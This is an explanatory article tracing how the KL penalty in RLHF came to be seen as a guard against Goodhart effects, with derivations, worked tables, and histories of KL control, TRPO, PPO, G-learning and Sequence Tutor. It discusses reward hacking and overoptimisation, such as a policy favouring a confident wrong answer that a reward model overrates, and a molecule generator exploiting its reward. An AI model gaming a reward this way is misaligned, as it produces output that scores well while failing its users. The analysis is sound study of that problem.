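# How the KL Penalty Came to Be Seen as a Guard Against Goodhart Effects

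## The penalty, the proxy and the question

A KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's outputs become less typical of the model that training began with, so a change is worthwhile only if it adds more to the reward than to the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the underlying measure in 1951. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the penalty as the most popular restraint on such training, used in most implementations as of 2026.

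The KL penalty is now often explained as a safeguard. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says it serves to preserve what the original model knew and to mitigate reward hacking, which means earning a high score in unintended ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) complained in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood", and their own account does not depend on the reward being wrong.

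### Policy, reference policy and reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adjusts the policy so that people judge its responses to be better. People would take far too long to grade every response during training, so a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments and scores the responses instead.

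*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) laid out the procedure in a form that later work largely adopted, and Lambert credits the paper with formalising much of the field's vocabulary. The team, at OpenAI, used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For each prompt, they drew four responses from the model and asked human labellers to pick the best. They fitted a reward model to those choices, then trained the policy against it with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy through a series of small updates. Five thousand comparisons were enough to steer story continuations towards a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. For summaries, they used 60,000 and kept collecting judgments as the policy changed.

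Most developers now train the model on example answers before reinforcement learning, to teach it to follow instructions. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it is when reinforcement learning starts. This copy is the reference policy, and the KL penalty measures how far the model being trained has moved from it.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the quality the score is meant to represent, because nobody can write that quality down as a formula. The two rewards should agree fairly well on responses like those the labellers compared, but they may not agree on others.

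### KL divergence and the penalised reward

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained policy gives response y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence of π from ρ on that prompt is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], summed over all responses y.

The fraction, called the density ratio, is how many times more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with each response weighted by how often the trained policy produces it. Natural logarithms give a value in nats. The value is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

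Because π supplies the weights, a response that was rare under the reference policy but is common under the trained one adds a great deal to the total, while a response that the trained policy has dropped adds almost nothing. This version is called reverse KL. Swapping π and ρ gives forward KL, which is generally a different number. Lambert points out that "KL distance", the usual phrase for how far training has moved a policy, is therefore imprecise, since a proper distance is the same in both directions.

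If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, any positive probability under π makes the divergence infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such a response remains unreachable. But language models that write one token at a time typically give every sequence some positive probability, as Dymetman (2026) observes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The penalty therefore discourages strange outputs but rules out hardly any of them.

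Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty inside the reward. In place of the reward model's score r(x,y), the policy trains on

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The penalized reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β dynamically so that the divergence settled at a chosen value, 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment.

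This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Put that expression for r into the objective and the reference policy cancels out, which leaves

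β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first part does not depend on π. The second part is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, usually abbreviated as π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and Dymetman both derive the result in a similar way.

In the formula, β also determines how much the odds between two responses shift. If one response scores higher than the other by exactly β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.72. If it scores higher by five times β, they rise by a factor of 148. Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared the two using a known reward function, for which they could estimate π* by sampling. After two million training episodes, a significant gap remained between the trained policy and π*, but more training largely closed it.

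### Three responses, worked by hand

Suppose a prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the model can give only three responses: a vague answer, a correct answer, or a long, confident and wrong answer. Their probabilities under the reference policy are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the vague and correct answers accurately, at 0 and 1, but it overrates length and confidence and scores the wrong answer at 5.

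At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e¹ ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. They sum to about 2.97, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the probabilities in the table. The other rows follow the same way.

| | Vague | Correct | Confident and wrong | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0 |
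| β = 5 | 0.647 | 0.328 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| β = 2 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.094 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| β = 1 | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 2.76 | −0.73 | 1.67 |
| β → 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 4.61 |

A light push against the proxy does a little good, because the correct answer gains probability along with the wrong one. Then the wrong answer takes over. By β = 1 the trained policy gives it about half the time, a density ratio of roughly 50, and the penalty does not object: at 3.91 nats for that response, the charge brings its score of 5 down to 1.09. The correct and the vague answers also come out at 1.09 once the penalty has been applied to them. That equality is what it means for the policy to be optimal, since no shift of probability from one response to another would raise the total. (The same row shows the asymmetry of the divergence. Computed in the forward direction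 it is 0.75 nats, less than half of 1.67.)

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, quoted by Lambert, wrote that any pattern seen in statistics tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy was a decent guide under the reference policy because the one response it scored wrongly hardly ever came up, but optimisation made that response common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimisation" to mean the stage at which further optimisation of the proxy hinders the true objective. In the example, this stage begins near β = 6.6, where expected true reward peaks at about 0.28. Below roughly β = 3.7, the trained policy is worse than the reference policy.

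Overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In overoptimisation, as Lambert describes it, the policy does get better at what the proxy measures, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. Every row of the table is the exact optimum for its β, so the results involve no sampling noise or training failure.

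The penalty helped a good deal. A true reward of −0.73 is bad, but it is better than the −2 reached with no penalty, and at β = 5 there is no loss. But the penalty did not distinguish the good change from the bad one. A policy that always gave the correct answer would have a true reward of 1 and sit only 1.24 nats from the reference policy, closer than the β = 1 policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training against faulty automatic checkers, makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The proxy column doesn't help with choosing β either, because it rises all the way down the table, and someone who saw only that column would pick the last row.

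*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because each β corresponds to some limit on KL divergence, and tightening that limit still leaves the policy maximising a wrong reward. That seems right, but a hedge is worth having when nobody can repair the proxy, and in the example a cautious β would have prevented nearly all the harm.

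### Three senses of "designed for"

Whether the KL penalty was designed to guard against Goodhart effects or only later came to be seen as a guard depends on what "designed for" means. People who discuss the penalty sometimes mean different things by it.

In the plainest sense, the penalty's purpose is the one researchers stated when they introduced it, but the stated purpose varies between papers. Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes in one sentence. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it is part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. Only the second of these is plainly the safety reading.

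A technique can also stay in use for an effect largely unrelated to the reason it was first proposed. Engineers try removing a term, find that something breaks, and put it back. For example, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) kept the penalty, despite other groups' recommendations to drop it, because training easily collapsed when it was removed. Evidence about this sense comes from comparisons with and without the term, and from what practitioners do once the supposed reason no longer applies.

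Whether the KL penalty provably protects against Goodhart effects doesn't depend on whether its inventors added it for convenience or as a safeguard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that it depends heavily on assumptions about the error in the proxy. When the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare enough, optimal policies under a weak enough penalty achieve arbitrarily high true reward. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

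Confusing these senses leads to bad arguments about both why the penalty was adopted and how well it works. Proving that a penalty limits some kinds of damage does not show that anyone adopted it for that reason, and the protection would be no weaker if it had arisen by accident.

### The exact-reward test

The purposes people have given for the penalty can be sorted by asking whether each would still apply if the reward were exactly right. If not, the penalty was compensating for errors or gaps in the reward, and the purpose belongs to the safety reading. Otherwise, the purpose has some other basis, even if the penalty also happens to limit Goodhart effects.

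In the rice example, the KL penalty has no protective purpose once the true reward replaces the proxy. The expected true reward is then 0.53 at β = 1 and 1 without the penalty, so the penalty only lowers it.

A reward is "exactly right" only if it includes everything that matters about a response. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward. They knew this reward function completely, but they still expected unconstrained training to produce incoherent text. The classifier wasn't exactly right because it scored only cheerfulness, and they wanted readable stories.

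Even a perfect reward scores responses one at a time, so the KL penalty could still serve a purpose. Korbak and colleagues argue that if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, and one sequence really were the best, we still would not want a language model that generated only that sequence. Training without the penalty has that policy as its optimum. They concede that for translation or summarisation a user may care only about the single best output, but they think a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty. How far preserving variety remains a reason for the penalty therefore depends on whether we want variety for its own sake.

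Dymetman gives a cleaner case, in which the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, and is never wrong. In his toy example, the reference policy gives three valid answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and splits the rest between two invalid ones. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as one that uses all three. With a penalty, as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the reference policy with the invalid answers removed and the proportions among valid ones kept. The penalty therefore determines which of the policies with equal reward is optimal. Dymetman warns that when a network cannot represent that ideal distribution, which he considers normal, lowering β tends to push it towards a few valid answers instead.

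Developers have run something close to this test since they began training on verifiable rewards, which come from a rule, such as a check of the final answer, rather than a learned model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) applies the safety reading almost word for word. It argues that the penalty helps keep a policy where a learned reward model is accurate and that a rule-based checker removes that worry, so it sets β to zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training long chains of reasoning, also drops the term, but it argues that such a model's distribution can move far from where it started and that the restriction is unnecessary.

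In the visual-spatial study, by contrast, training collapsed without the penalty even though the rewards were rule-based. The study suggests that peculiarities of its task may be responsible. Its rewards were also inexact. The model learned to leave its reasoning section blank, and adding a reward for length led it to pad its output with more empty sections. The collapse might therefore, in principle, have been a Goodhart effect, but this is doubtful because a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. By the formula for the optimum, a coefficient that small would let a reward gap of 1 multiply the odds between two responses by e to the power of 10,000, which is effectively no restraint on where training ends up. The penalty more likely kept training stable along the way.

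## Tractability and stability: what KL terms did in control theory and reinforcement learning

Control theorists were using KL terms more than a decade before Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human preferences. Early work in control and reinforcement learning used these terms mainly to turn a hard optimisation problem into a linear one, to keep each policy update small, and to stop a learner from relying on noisy estimates too soon. The reference distribution was different in each case, but it was never a pretrained model.

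### KL control and the linear Bellman equation

Optimal control deals with steering a system over time at the lowest total cost. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the controller chooses an action in state x and incurs a cost, and the system moves to a next state x′ with probabilities that depend on the action. An action with a low immediate cost may lead to high costs later, so the controller needs to know each state's cost-to-go, v(x), which is the expected total cost from x onwards under the best possible choices. The Bellman equation defines v(x) as the smallest achievable sum of the immediate cost and the expected cost-to-go of the next state. Solving it generally means searching repeatedly over all the actions at every state.

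Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), looked for a class of problems that avoids this search. His controller doesn't pick from a list of actions. It chooses the probabilities of the next state, u(x′|x), directly. It also pays for departing from the passive dynamics p(x′|x), which describe how the system moves when left alone. On a network of roads, for instance, the passive dynamics might be a random walk. The immediate cost is

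q(x) + KL(u‖p),

where the state cost q(x) can be any function that says how undesirable a state is.

*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the KL term is needed because a controller that could choose any probabilities without penalty would simply jump to the lowest-cost state, leaving no interesting problem to solve. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) also requires u to be zero wherever p is zero, which excludes physically impossible moves.

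The derivation, which Todorov sets out in most detail in the supplement to the 2009 paper, starts by defining the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). States with a low cost-to-go have a high desirability. At state x, the controller has to minimise

Σ u(x′|x) · [log (u(x′|x) / p(x′|x)) + v(x′)], summed over next states x′.

Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the bracket equals log [u(x′|x) / (p(x′|x) z(x′))]. This looks like the inside of a KL divergence, except that the products p·z do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, G(x) = Σ p(x′|x) z(x′), fixes that and turns the whole expression into

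−log G(x) + KL(u ‖ p·z/G(x)).

Only the KL divergence depends on u, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match. The best transition probabilities are therefore

u*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / G(x).

With this choice, the Bellman equation becomes v(x) = q(x) − log G(x). Changing the signs and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation no longer contains a minimisation. Each unknown z is multiplied only by known numbers, so the values for all the states solve a system of linear equations. If later costs count for less than earlier ones, however, a power of z appears inside the sum and the equation is no longer linear.

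The formula for u* has the same form as the policy that maximises the penalised reward in RLHF, π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The two match when the next state is a whole response, the passive dynamics are the reference policy ρ, and the cost-to-go is −r/β.

Suppose a state has two successors, A and B, that are equally likely under the passive dynamics and have costs-to-go of 0 and 2. Their desirabilities are e⁰ = 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so G = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.568. The best controller moves to A with probability 0.5/0.568 ≈ 0.88 and to B with probability 0.12. Its KL divergence is about 0.33 and its expected later cost is 0.24, for a total cost of 0.57. Leaving the system alone would give a total of 1, and always moving to A would give log 2 ≈ 0.69, all of it KL divergence. So the controller should sometimes let the system go to B, even though A has the lower cost-to-go, because ruling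 B out would add more KL divergence than it would remove in later costs.

Todorov describes the same cost as a set of prices. Before each move, the controller sets the price it will pay (or collect, if negative) for every possible next state. In this example, it pays 0.57 if the system goes to A and collects 1.43 if it goes to B. Its expected payment is 0.33, which is the KL divergence.

Hilbert Kappen arrived at a similar theory from continuous systems. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper also define the control cost as a KL divergence from the uncontrolled dynamics, and their optimum is again those dynamics reweighted by exponentiated costs. They credit a 2005 paper by Kappen with an earlier result of this type. The 2022 survey *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* traces KL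 control to Todorov and Kappen. It describes the key idea as finding a formula for the optimal action and then a transformation that makes the Bellman equation linear.

### A cost of acting, or a price for easy mathematics

The KL term in these papers can be read as a real cost. If a system moves continuously under random noise of size σ and the controller pushes it with force u for a short time h, the KL divergence between the pushed and unpushed motion is h‖u‖²/2σ², the familiar quadratic energy cost. Todorov calls KL divergence a sensible way to measure control energy. On this reading the term is part of the goal, so a robot that reaches the same place with less effort has done better. *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes the terms slightly differently, saying that the state cost specifies the learner's objective and the KL term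 accounts for the cost of control.

Some problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, have no such cost of control. To fit the shortest-path problem into his framework, Todorov assigns a fixed cost ρ to every step spent away from the destination and makes ρ so large that the KL cost hardly matters. He tried this on a map of internet routers with 190,914 nodes. At ρ = 40, rounding the answers down recovered every shortest path length exactly, about five times faster than conventional dynamic programming. The KL term distorts the problem here. He accepts this because the term makes the equation linear, and he reduces the distortion as far as the computer's numerical precision allows. Anyone using the KL term to guard against errors in q would instead want it to be large enough to affect the solution.

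KL control therefore passes the exact-reward test, because the KL term would serve all the same purposes if the state cost were exactly right. The theory assumes that it is, and neither of Todorov's papers considers a controller that minimises the wrong cost.

Todorov comes closest with a method for inferring an unknown cost from the behaviour of an optimal controller. He demonstrated it on a simulated car on a hill, using 20 observed transitions from each state. The method could not recover the cost-to-go for states that never appeared as the outcome of a transition. He does not suggest using a KL penalty to keep a new controller away from states where the inferred costs have no data behind them, though a modern reader might find that use obvious.

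The computational advantage also carries over only partly to language models. Normalising the RLHF optimum requires a sum over every possible response, and there are too many to enumerate, so developers train towards the optimum instead of solving for it.

### Why large updates go wrong

Reinforcement learning usually has no formula for the best policy. A learner collects experience with its current policy, estimates which actions did better than the policy's average in the same state, and makes those actions more likely. How much better an action does than that average is called its advantage. It is difficult to decide how far to change the policy before collecting new experience.

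Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity. The gain from switching to a new policy equals the average advantage of its actions, measured against the old policy and weighted by how often the new policy visits each state. Those frequencies are unknown until the new policy is run, so the learner uses the old policy's instead. The resulting estimate is accurate for small policy changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

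For example, suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions and can take the main road or a shortcut at each. Taking exactly one shortcut earns 1, taking neither earns 0, and taking both earns −10 because the robot ends up in a ditch. The old policy always takes the main road, so under that policy each shortcut, tried on its own, has an advantage of 1. If a new policy takes the shortcut with probability α at each junction, the local estimate of the gain is 2α, but the true gain is 2α(1−α) − 10α², or 2α − 12α².

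| Probability of a shortcut at each junction | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.083 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| 0.167 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | −10 |

The estimate leaves out the ditch because the old policy never reaches the second junction by a shortcut. The estimate is wrong only when the new policy departs from the old one twice, and the chance of that grows with α². Schulman and colleagues explain their general bound in the same way. The local estimate accounts for the first disagreement between the two policies but not for later ones, so its error is of the order of the squared probability of disagreement.

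Sham Kakade and John Langford had proved a bound of this kind in 2002 for new policies that are mixtures of the old policy and another one. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of policies. In terms of KL divergence, their result is

true performance of the new policy ≥ local estimate − C · (largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state).

The constant C is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. A learner that knows the advantages exactly and maximises the right-hand side at every update never gets worse.

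In practice, the constant makes this guarantee nearly useless. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, C is about 39,600 times ε, and the resulting steps are tiny. TRPO, the algorithm the team actually proposed, replaces the penalty with a limit, δ, on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. The policies within this limit form the trust region. The team set δ at 0.01 in their robot experiments. For the delivery robot, this value would allow a shortcut probability of about 1 per cent, at which the estimated and true gains nearly agree.

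Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated robots, and it learned to make them swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient, a closely related method with a fixed KL penalty coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit, learned to swim but never to hop or walk forward. This is good evidence that controlling the size of the update matters, though each learning curve averaged only five runs.

TRPO averages the log ratio under the old policy, so its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the RLHF penalty. The guarantee holds for either direction because, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the same inequality bounds the gap between the policies in both cases.

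### From trust regions to PPO

PPO, the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, has the same aim but is simpler. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) presents two versions. The better known one clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to a range from 1−ε to 1+ε, where ε is here a small number set in advance. With ε = 0.2, if a good action had probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 earns no further credit in that update. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the usual reason for clipping, which is that it prevents excessively large updates and so makes training more stable.

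The other version of PPO subtracts a KL penalty and adjusts its coefficient β after each update. β doubles if the divergence exceeds 1.5 times the target and halves if it falls below the target divided by 1.5. This penalty did worse than clipping in the paper's experiments, and the paper includes it only as an important baseline.

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks.

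A language model trained with PPO is often under two separate restraints that are easy to confuse. Clipping discourages large changes from the previous version of the policy, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the frozen reference policy. Setting the penalty's coefficient β to zero leaves the clipping in place.

The choice of reference policy matters greatly over a whole training run, because a trust region moves with the policy. Five hundred updates, each within 0.01 nats of the last policy, can take a model far from where it started, and the limit never pulls it back. The limit may slow overoptimisation, but if the reward favours a bad response, the policy can still reach it in small steps.

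### Does a trust region guard against a bad proxy?

In the robot table, as in the table for the rice example, a number the learner can see keeps rising while the outcome that matters starts to fall. Schulman and colleagues call the local estimate a "surrogate" and contrast it with the "true objective". A reader could easily take this for an early account of Goodhart effects.

But the surrogate and the true objective in TRPO use the same reward. The surrogate's only error is in how often the new policy will visit each state, and new experience corrects it. Once the delivery robot has taken both shortcuts a few times, the next estimate includes the ditch. The reward model in the rice example, by contrast, scores the confident wrong answer at 5 however often the policy gives it. Small steps help when new data corrects the estimate after each one, which doesn't happen with a fixed reward model.

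Trust regions are therefore also useful when the reward is exact. The robot's rewards were correct throughout, but the large update still failed. Developers still need to limit their updates when the reward is a rule rather than a learned model. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* builds on TRPO's bound for training on verifiable rewards.

In one TRPO experiment, the reward didn't capture what the researchers wanted. They wanted the two-legged walker to walk smoothly and not hop, so they changed the reward by adding a penalty for strong impacts of the feet on the ground. They left the KL limit at 0.01, as in every other experiment.

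*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) separates the two jobs more formally. It addresses problems where an agent must maximise reward while keeping certain costs below a limit. The trust region has the same role as in TRPO, approximating a lower bound on performance, and it guarantees a limit on how much worse a single update can make things. The requirements on the agent's behaviour are separate constraints.

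### Over-estimation and G-learning

G-learning comes closer to a Goodhart rationale. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) introduced it to fix a weakness of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of every action in every state. Q-learning updates its estimate for one state using the lowest estimated cost among the actions available in the next state. When the estimates are noisy, the lowest is more likely than the others to be an underestimate.

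Suppose two actions both cost 10, and the estimate for each is independently either 9 or 11 with equal chance. At least one estimate is 9 in three cases out of four, so the lower of the two averages 9.5. Neither estimate is biased, but picking the lower one creates a bias of 0.5. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 9. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. In Q-learning the error also spreads, because each optimistic estimate feeds into the estimates for earlier states.

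Fox and colleagues add a KL penalty for departing from a simple prior policy, which in all their experiments is uniform: every action is equally likely. With the penalty, the hard minimum becomes a soft one,

−β log Σ ρ(a) exp(−G(a)/β),

where G(a) is the estimated cost of action a, including future penalties, and ρ is the uniform policy. (They write β for the inverse of this coefficient; the formula here follows the convention used for RLHF.) At β = 1, a pair of estimates of 9 and 11 gives 9.57 instead of 9. Over all the cases in the two-action example, the average is 9.78, so the penalty removes more than half of the bias. A very large β would remove all of it here, but only because the two actions are equally good. When one is truly worse, averaging over both makes the next state look more expensive than it needs to be. Fox and colleagues show that some value of β in between leaves the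 update unbiased, although their proof does not say how to find it.

They therefore start with a strong penalty and reduce it in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The estimates improve as samples accumulate, so the learner can rely on them more.

They tested this on a grid of 64 squares, some blocked by walls, where each move could end in a random slide. When the cost of each step was noisy too, G-learning beat Q-learning and the other algorithms on every measure, averaged over 100 runs: the bias of the estimates, their absolute error and the quality of the learned policy. But the researchers had used five preliminary runs in each setting to choose how fast the penalty should fade, and the other algorithms did not need this tuning.

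An algorithm that never let the penalty fade and always updated towards the uniform policy beat ordinary Q-learning early on in every setting, and then got worse. The KL penalty helped while the estimates were poor but hurt performance once they were good.

This resembles Goodhart's law. The learner optimises a flawed estimate, optimisation selects for the estimate's errors, and a penalty on departing from a default policy limits the harm. If "proxy" means any estimate that someone maximises, G-learning is already a defence against over-optimising a proxy.

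Under the exact-reward test, however, the penalty in G-learning addresses noisy estimates rather than an error in the reward. The costs that the learner observes are noisy samples of the right quantity. Even if the cost function were exactly right and fully known, the learner would still have to estimate long-run costs from random moves, and the penalty would still help. Only exact knowledge of those long-run costs would make it unnecessary. Fox and colleagues expect the learner to approach this with enough data, so their penalty goes to zero. A systematic error in a reward model, by contrast, doesn't go away when the policy generates more responses. Correcting it takes new human judgments, such as those Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting for their summaries.

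The uniform policy also serves a different purpose from the reference policy in RLHF. Fox and colleagues write that a prior should represent "all of our prior knowledge, but nothing more", and their uniform prior represents no knowledge. It is useful because it doesn't favor any action, whereas the safety interpretation of RLHF's KL penalty depends on the reference policy producing reasonable responses.

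A method published by Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel in 2014 may be an even closer relative of the safety reading. According to Schulman and colleagues, whose team included both men, it used a KL constraint to discourage the policy from straying outside the regions where a learned dynamics model was valid. This would be almost exactly the second of the three purposes that Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019 if the learned model were of reward instead of dynamics. But the model predicted how the robot would move, not how good the result would be, so the constraint would have been needed even with an exact reward.

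Another line of work led to the use of a pretrained reference. Konrad Rawlik and colleagues had developed Ψ-learning, a KL-control algorithm that used the policy from the previous iteration as its reference, much as a trust region does. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) adapted Ψ-learning and G-learning to networks that generate melodies and molecules. They replaced the reference policies, which were the previous policy in Ψ-learning and the uniform policy in G-learning, with a frozen network trained on data.

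## Fluency and retention: the pretrained model as a prior

Using a frozen, trained network as the reference gave the KL penalty a purpose it had not had in control theory, which was to preserve what a model had already learned. Sequence Tutor (Jaques et al., released in 2016 and published in 2017) aimed to improve networks that compose by predicting the next note. Their melodies tended to wander or get stuck on one note. Rules of composition can correct these faults and are easy to turn into a reward, but a network trained only on the rules may lose what it learned from real songs.

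Earlier teams had accepted that loss. They pretrained a network, then used reinforcement learning to raise a score such as BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. They treated the score as a full definition of the task and pretraining as only a starting point, so they let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned in pretraining.

### Melodies and molecules

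Jaques and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs. They used its weights to start the networks that would go on learning, and kept one copy fixed as the reference policy. The objective was to maximise

E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q‖p),

where τ is a whole melody, r is its score under the rules, q is the distribution being trained and p is the fixed one. Multiplying through by c gives E[r(τ)] − c · KL(q‖p), so c is the coefficient β under another name.

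For each new note a that follows the notes s, the objective sums r(s,a)/c, log p(a|s) and −log π(a|s). The second term favours notes that are likely under the fixed network. The third averages to the policy's entropy, so it favours variety.

The team compared three algorithms. The simplest was Q-learning with log p added to the reward. It leaves out the entropy term, so its optimal policy always picks the same note in the same situation. The team restored some variety afterwards by sampling notes according to their estimated values. Ψ-learning and G-learning both use the full objective and in theory have the same optimum, but G-learning learns only a correction to the fixed network's probabilities and multiplies the two whenever it chooses a note.

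The rules came from a text on melodic composition. They rewarded melodies for staying in key, starting on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs. Repeating a note too often cost 100 points. The team generated 100,000 melodies from each network, with c at 0.5:

| | Pretrained only | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
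| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes belonging to a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

All three algorithms nearly eliminated the repetition. G-learning did much worse on key and leaps. It shares an optimum with Ψ-learning, so the difference probably comes from how training went rather than from the objective.

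The team also trained a network on the rules alone to check whether the penalty preserved anything. Its notes ended with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the fixed network, or a probability of about 0.026, which is about what random choice among the 38 possible actions at each step would give. All three penalised networks stayed above this level through three million training steps.

Listeners then made 192 comparisons between pairs of melodies. They preferred all three penalised networks to the pretrained one, and they preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. But the test didn't include the network trained on rules alone. The results therefore show that adding rules to a pretrained model made better melodies, but provide little evidence about what the penalty contributed. They also provide little evidence about diversity, because someone comparing two melodies can't tell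 whether the next thousand will sound the same.

The second experiment generated molecules, written as strings of characters. Only 30.3 per cent of the pretrained network's strings described a valid molecule. The reward covered validity, ease of synthesis, overall drug-likeness and logP (a solubility measure relevant to drugs). With c at 2.85, validity rose to 35.8 per cent and average logP from 2.07 to 4.21, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 even though it was part of the reward. The trained network tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon, which did well on the other measures. Because carbon was also highly likely under the pretrained network, a penalty for unusual outputs could do little to discourage these molecules.

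The team also found that the model could exploit the reward by repeatedly producing a one-letter molecule, or by producing a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. They added hand-written penalties for strings that were shorter than any in the training data or had longer runs of carbon. They don't say whether the KL penalty was active when they noticed the problem, but they evidently did not expect it to be enough.

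### What the first users distrusted

Jaques and colleagues stayed close to the pretrained network mainly to keep what it had learned from data and to keep its outputs diverse. A third reason was that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and they described their own music rules as "an incomplete measure of task success". Researchers therefore already distrusted the reward when they first used KL control to hold a sequence model near its pretrained version, well before the technique became part of RLHF.

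They did not fully trust the data either, because it could contain biases, and a network trained on it had learned to repeat the same note most of the time. Their method combined two imperfect guides so that each could offset some of the other's faults.

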